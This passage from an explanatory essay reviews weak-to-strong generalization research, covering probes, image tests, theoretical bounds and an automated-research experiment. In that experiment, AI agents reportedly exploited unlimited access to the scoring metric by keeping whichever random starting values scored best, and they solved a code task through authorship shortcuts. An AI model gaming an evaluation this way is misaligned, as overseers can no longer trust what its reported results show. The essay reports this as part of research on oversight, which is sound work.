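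One would expect this result if the student already had a good idea of the answers. But the same term reinforces a student's confident mistakes. It slightly worsened results for smaller students, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm.

### Did training reveal the knowledge or build it?

Burns and colleagues also looked for this knowledge in the hidden states. They trained linear probes on the final layer with true labels and averaged the results over some of the language tasks.

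| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model | 72 |
| Probe on the model after weak training | 78 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels | 82 |

Training on weak labels made the true answers easier to read from the hidden states, closing 6 of the 10 points between the probe's accuracy before this training and that of full fine-tuning. The probe on the weakly trained model was also noticeably more accurate than that model's own answers, though part of that lead may come from the true labels used to train the probe.

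These figures do not show whether the pretrained model already had the extra information or learned to compute it during weak training. The model may have held the information in an earlier layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read, in which case weak training only moved or rearranged it. Probing every layer of the pretrained model would help to decide between these possibilities. If a probe on a middle layer already reached 78 per cent, weak training would have added little.

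Stronger evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which they kept all the models' parameters fixed and trained only a linear classifier on the student's hidden states, using weak labels. The results followed a similar pattern to those of full fine-tuning. Since the student itself could not change, the classifier must have used information already in the hidden states. Full fine-tuning still gave better results, so existing information explains only part of its success.

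On the language tasks, strong models may outdo their supervisors simply because their pretraining text contained similar questions with answers. To rule this out, Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 pictures. The students were linear classifiers on the hidden states of two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels.

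AlexNet's labels were right 56.6 per cent of the time. The student built on the first DINO model reached 60.7 per cent against a ceiling of 63.7, for a PGR of about 58 per cent. The student built on the other reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of about 42 per cent. Neither DINO model could have learned the category names during pretraining, so training on the weak labels must have drawn on distinctions that the models had already formed from images alone. However, telling kinds of object apart is much simpler than judging whether a program follows an instruction.

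### Why did preferences between replies go so badly?

Large pretrained models can write good chatbot replies with a suitable prompt, but training them as reward models on weak labels gave a PGR of only 10 per cent. This is evidence that the ability to produce good work does not always come with an easily elicited ability to judge it.

Burns and colleagues respond that the comparison of replies may not be salient, or prominently represented, in pretrained models. To test this, they first trained the student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, both good and bad, without any human ratings. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

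The gain fits their explanation, but the extra training may also have taught the student something new about replies. That training also improved models trained on true labels. The explanation also risks being circular, because if a task counts as salient whenever weak labels work, salience cannot explain why they work. Burns and colleagues list how to define salience well as an open question. A useful definition would need an independent measure, such as how accurately a probe can recover the answer before any training on weak labels.

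In tests by Canavan and colleagues, methods without labels often picked out a more prominent property, such as toxicity in news comments, instead of the one in the prompt. Weak labels could help because even inaccurate ones indicate which property the researchers want.

A 2026 Anthropic experiment suggests that better methods can recover much more on this kind of task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a pretrained one with 4 billion, again on choosing the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 within five days.

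One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the student's hidden states directly. It runs contrast-consistent search on the student to find a direction without labels, then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better". It gives more weight to training examples where the direction and the weak label agree. It then adjusts the student to pick the same reply confidently when the order of the two replies is swapped. The method's success suggests that the pretrained model had a usable representation of which reply was better.

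But the agents had help that a human supervisor of a stronger model would lack. They could submit predictions and see the resulting PGR as often as they liked, so the true labels guided their search. They sometimes exploited this by trying many random starting values and keeping whichever scored best. The researchers also adapted another of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training data, but it improved accuracy by only half a point, which was within the margin of error. The method relied on the pretrained model's preferences between pairs of replies, and these were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking the model would have produced stronger preferences.

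### Weak labels for code

The same project included a task much closer to the original claim, in which the student had to judge whether programs solved their problems correctly. Most existing methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap. The agents' best method also worked on code. Another method, which relied on the student's judgements before training, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those judgements were much weaker.

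A high PGR on this task would not have shown that the student knew which programs were right, because the agents found ways to solve it without the weak labels or the student's abilities. One way was to group the programs by the model that wrote them, then work out which groups contained more correct programs. Authorship may also explain part of the success of probes on code, and this result shows that it can be a useful shortcut. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts by drawing programs from several models and balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty.

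### Mistakes that the student can copy

Burns and colleagues tested how much a student's improvement over its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes in the supervisor's labels. They gave the student a model's full hidden states for science questions and gave the supervisor only some of the numbers in them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on them. When they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, students became much more accurate than their labels.

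In a more extreme test on the language tasks, they added a sentence to each prompt stating the supervisor's answer, which made it trivial to copy. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students had the same pretraining with and without the added sentence, so whatever they knew about the tasks was not enough to produce weak-to-strong generalization.

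In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they could have fit the labels more closely. Many students improved at first, then got worse as they learned the mistakes. Stopping training at the best point, which the researchers could identify only with true labels, raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 points.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out which mistakes a student will copy. They assume that pretraining has fixed both models' hidden states and that fine-tuning only fits a linear function to them. They also assume that the hidden states have a main part, whose patterns hold up on new data, and a remainder that behaves like noise. Their result is

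gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / n

The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's. The vector y holds the n true labels. The matrix P_w keeps the part of y that the weak model can express with the main part of its hidden states, so (I − P_w)y is what the weak model gets wrong. P_s then keeps the part of those mistakes that the strong model can express, and the student copies only that part.

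In their simplest case, the models predict a single number y, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The strong model's hidden states contain y. The weak model's contain only a noisy version, √0.6·y + √0.4·z, where z is unrelated to y and has the same average and variance. The weak model's best prediction is about 0.6y + 0.49z. Its error is 0.4y − 0.49z, for an average squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The strong model trains on these predictions, but its hidden states contain nothing that corresponds to z, so on new items it predicts 0.6y and its average squared error is only 0.16.

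The student can even memorise the noisy weak labels of its training examples without repeating the noise on new examples. It succeeds because its hidden states contain y but not z. If they also contained z, it would learn the supervisor's full error.

Xue and colleagues used the formula to derive a measure of this overlap that needs no labels. Across tests involving 52 language models, the measure correlated strongly with the student's error. The correlation held even when they fine-tuned all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter student, a case the theory does not cover. The measure has four adjustable settings, so some of the correlation may come from tuning them.

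### How much must the student know already?

Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model already has the whole skill. In their theory, a pretrained model is a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and the supervisor demonstrates the right concept with some mistakes. They prove that if the strong model is trained on these demonstrations with nothing to keep it close to its original version, its expected error is at least as large as the supervisor's systematic error. If training does keep it close, it also retains some of its original bias.

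Their alternative is to put some of the weak examples in a prompt, have the strong model answer the remaining questions, and train on those answers. The examples then only have to identify the concept. Suppose there are two concepts, equally likely at first, and each example is on average twice as likely under the right one. After ten examples, the odds in its favour are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, even if all the examples contain mistakes. In the proof, the chance of choosing a wrong concept also shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any of the other concepts and that the examples are independent.

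In their experiments, weak models taught stronger ones to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other examples in its prompt, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. Training strong models directly on the weak answers taught them the style but made them less accurate than before. On mathematics problems, this direct training also often lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy, while training on the answers GPT-3.5 gave with examples in its prompt raised it.

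These results support the idea that a strong model can supply knowledge its supervisor lacks, but not that plain training on weak labels is a good way to elicit it. The strong models had already been instruction-trained, and their accuracy on these tasks was visible before the experiment, so it was not latent.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that the student knows less. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace of s dimensions that contains the right direction, but the student still has to find the direction. They prove that a weak supervisor can guide it there in a number of training steps that grows as s^1.5 and does not depend on the full number of dimensions, d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, s^1.5 is 1,000. Without knowledge of the subspace, any method would need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d, here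 10,000. (These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.)

This result offers a middle position on whether training reveals knowledge or builds it, since pretraining supplies the subspace and the weak labels supply the direction within it. But the proof assumes a supervisor that is already nearly right about the task, and it never guarantees that the student will be more accurate than the supervisor. It mainly explains how a student can learn quickly from a weak supervisor while keeping its other abilities. The only experiments use artificial data.

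Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat pretraining as a good starting point. In their model, the label depends on one direction in the data, and the data vary most along a nearby direction. Pretraining finds that nearby direction, as the principal-component method for probes does. A student that starts from a random direction fails to learn the task even from true labels, because in d dimensions a random direction typically has an alignment of only about 1/√d with the right one. For d = 10,000, the alignment is about 0.01, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

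If pretraining brings the student close enough to the right direction and the supervisor's bias is small enough, its expected squared distance from that direction has an upper limit:

limit = r × D₀ + (1 − r) × D

The factor r starts at 1 and shrinks during training. D₀ is the limit at the start, and D depends on the size of the training steps and the supervisor's bias. If the initial alignment is 0.7, D₀ is 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. If D is 0.2, the limit is 0.4 when r reaches 0.5 and never falls below 0.2. The theorem does not relate the limit to the supervisor's own distance, so it does not guarantee that the student will outperform the supervisor.

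In simulations, students with an initial alignment of 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Those that started at 0.7 or higher quickly did, but with much longer training they slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level.

Yao and colleagues then tested 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each version as a student to judge how helpful or harmless chatbot replies were, using labels from supervisor models with about 1 billion parameters. Students built on the earliest versions did worse than their supervisors. Later versions did better, until the improvement levelled off. In one comparison, the accuracy of a probe on the pretrained model accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the student's accuracy.

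This is good evidence that pretraining matters. One would expect the link with probe accuracy, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on fixed hidden states and differed from the probes mainly in their labels. Showing the same link when all of the student's parameters can change would be stronger evidence.

### Explanations that need less knowledge

A student can outdo its supervisor by averaging out mistakes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 very similar items and gets a random 30 per cent of them wrong. The student trains on 700 right labels and 300 wrong ones, learns the majority answer and is right every time. It needs to represent the items as similar, but it does not need stored knowledge of the answer. This explanation fits the results of the experiments with random mistakes. But real supervisors' mistakes follow patterns, and the students in the main experiments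 learned some of those mistakes.

Regularization, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its labels too closely, could have a similar effect. Stored knowledge is not always necessary, because theoretical work has produced weak-to-strong generalization through regularization without pretraining, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. One of the papers cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that such generalization can occur "even in random feature networks", whose features come from random weights instead of training.

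Burns and colleagues tried to restrain the student by penalising large weights, switching off parts of the network at random during training, and limiting how much each layer could change. None of these gave a significant improvement. Stopping training early did help, so how long the student trains seems to matter more than general limits on its flexibility.

Alternatively, the supervisor may be right mostly on easy items, and the student may learn the task from those. Burns and colleagues tested part of this by training chess models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well, so this explanation is more plausible there. But training on just the supervisor's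 most confident labels helped only when the labels were very poor.

EleutherAI repeated the main experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also found that the confidence loss had little effect on models of about this size.

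EleutherAI's team also tried to use the student's stored knowledge more directly, by training probes on a middle layer of the pretrained Llama model with the weak labels. In separate tests, they used the probes' predictions as answers, dropped the tenth of the training data on which probe and supervisor disagreed most, and replaced the supervisor's labels with the probe's. All three methods did worse overall than simply training the student on the weak labels. If the right answer had been the most prominent pattern in that layer, the probes should have found it even from flawed labels.

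The team suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly all the model's knowledge of these tasks. But students often performed worse than models trained on true labels, so either some knowledge remained hidden or training on true labels added new knowledge. In the team's general account, the weak supervisor's labels favour its rules of thumb, while pretraining has given the student a stronger prior expectation of the right answer. If so, stored knowledge and regularization are compatible explanations, because the knowledge makes some ways of fitting the labels easier than others.

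### Human supervisors and knowledge beyond the text

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiments may make the problem look too easy. One is that their students were not trained to imitate small language models, whereas models that learn from human writing are trained extensively to predict people. A strong model may therefore copy a programmer's mistakes much more easily than GPT-2's, which is the human-simulator problem again. The tests with easily copied labels suggest that such copying could remove most of the benefit.

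Pretrained models are much better than people at judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, but Wen and colleagues found that prompts with human labels did not bring out the models' full ability. This is a small example of what could happen when the weak supervisors are human.

The other difference is the source of the knowledge. Pretraining text contains many questions like those in the language tasks, whereas reinforcement learning may give a future model abilities that no person has described. Such abilities may be harder to elicit. The image experiment shows that weak labels can bring out distinctions that a model formed without labels, but it does not test knowledge that people lack, because people can easily name what is in most pictures.
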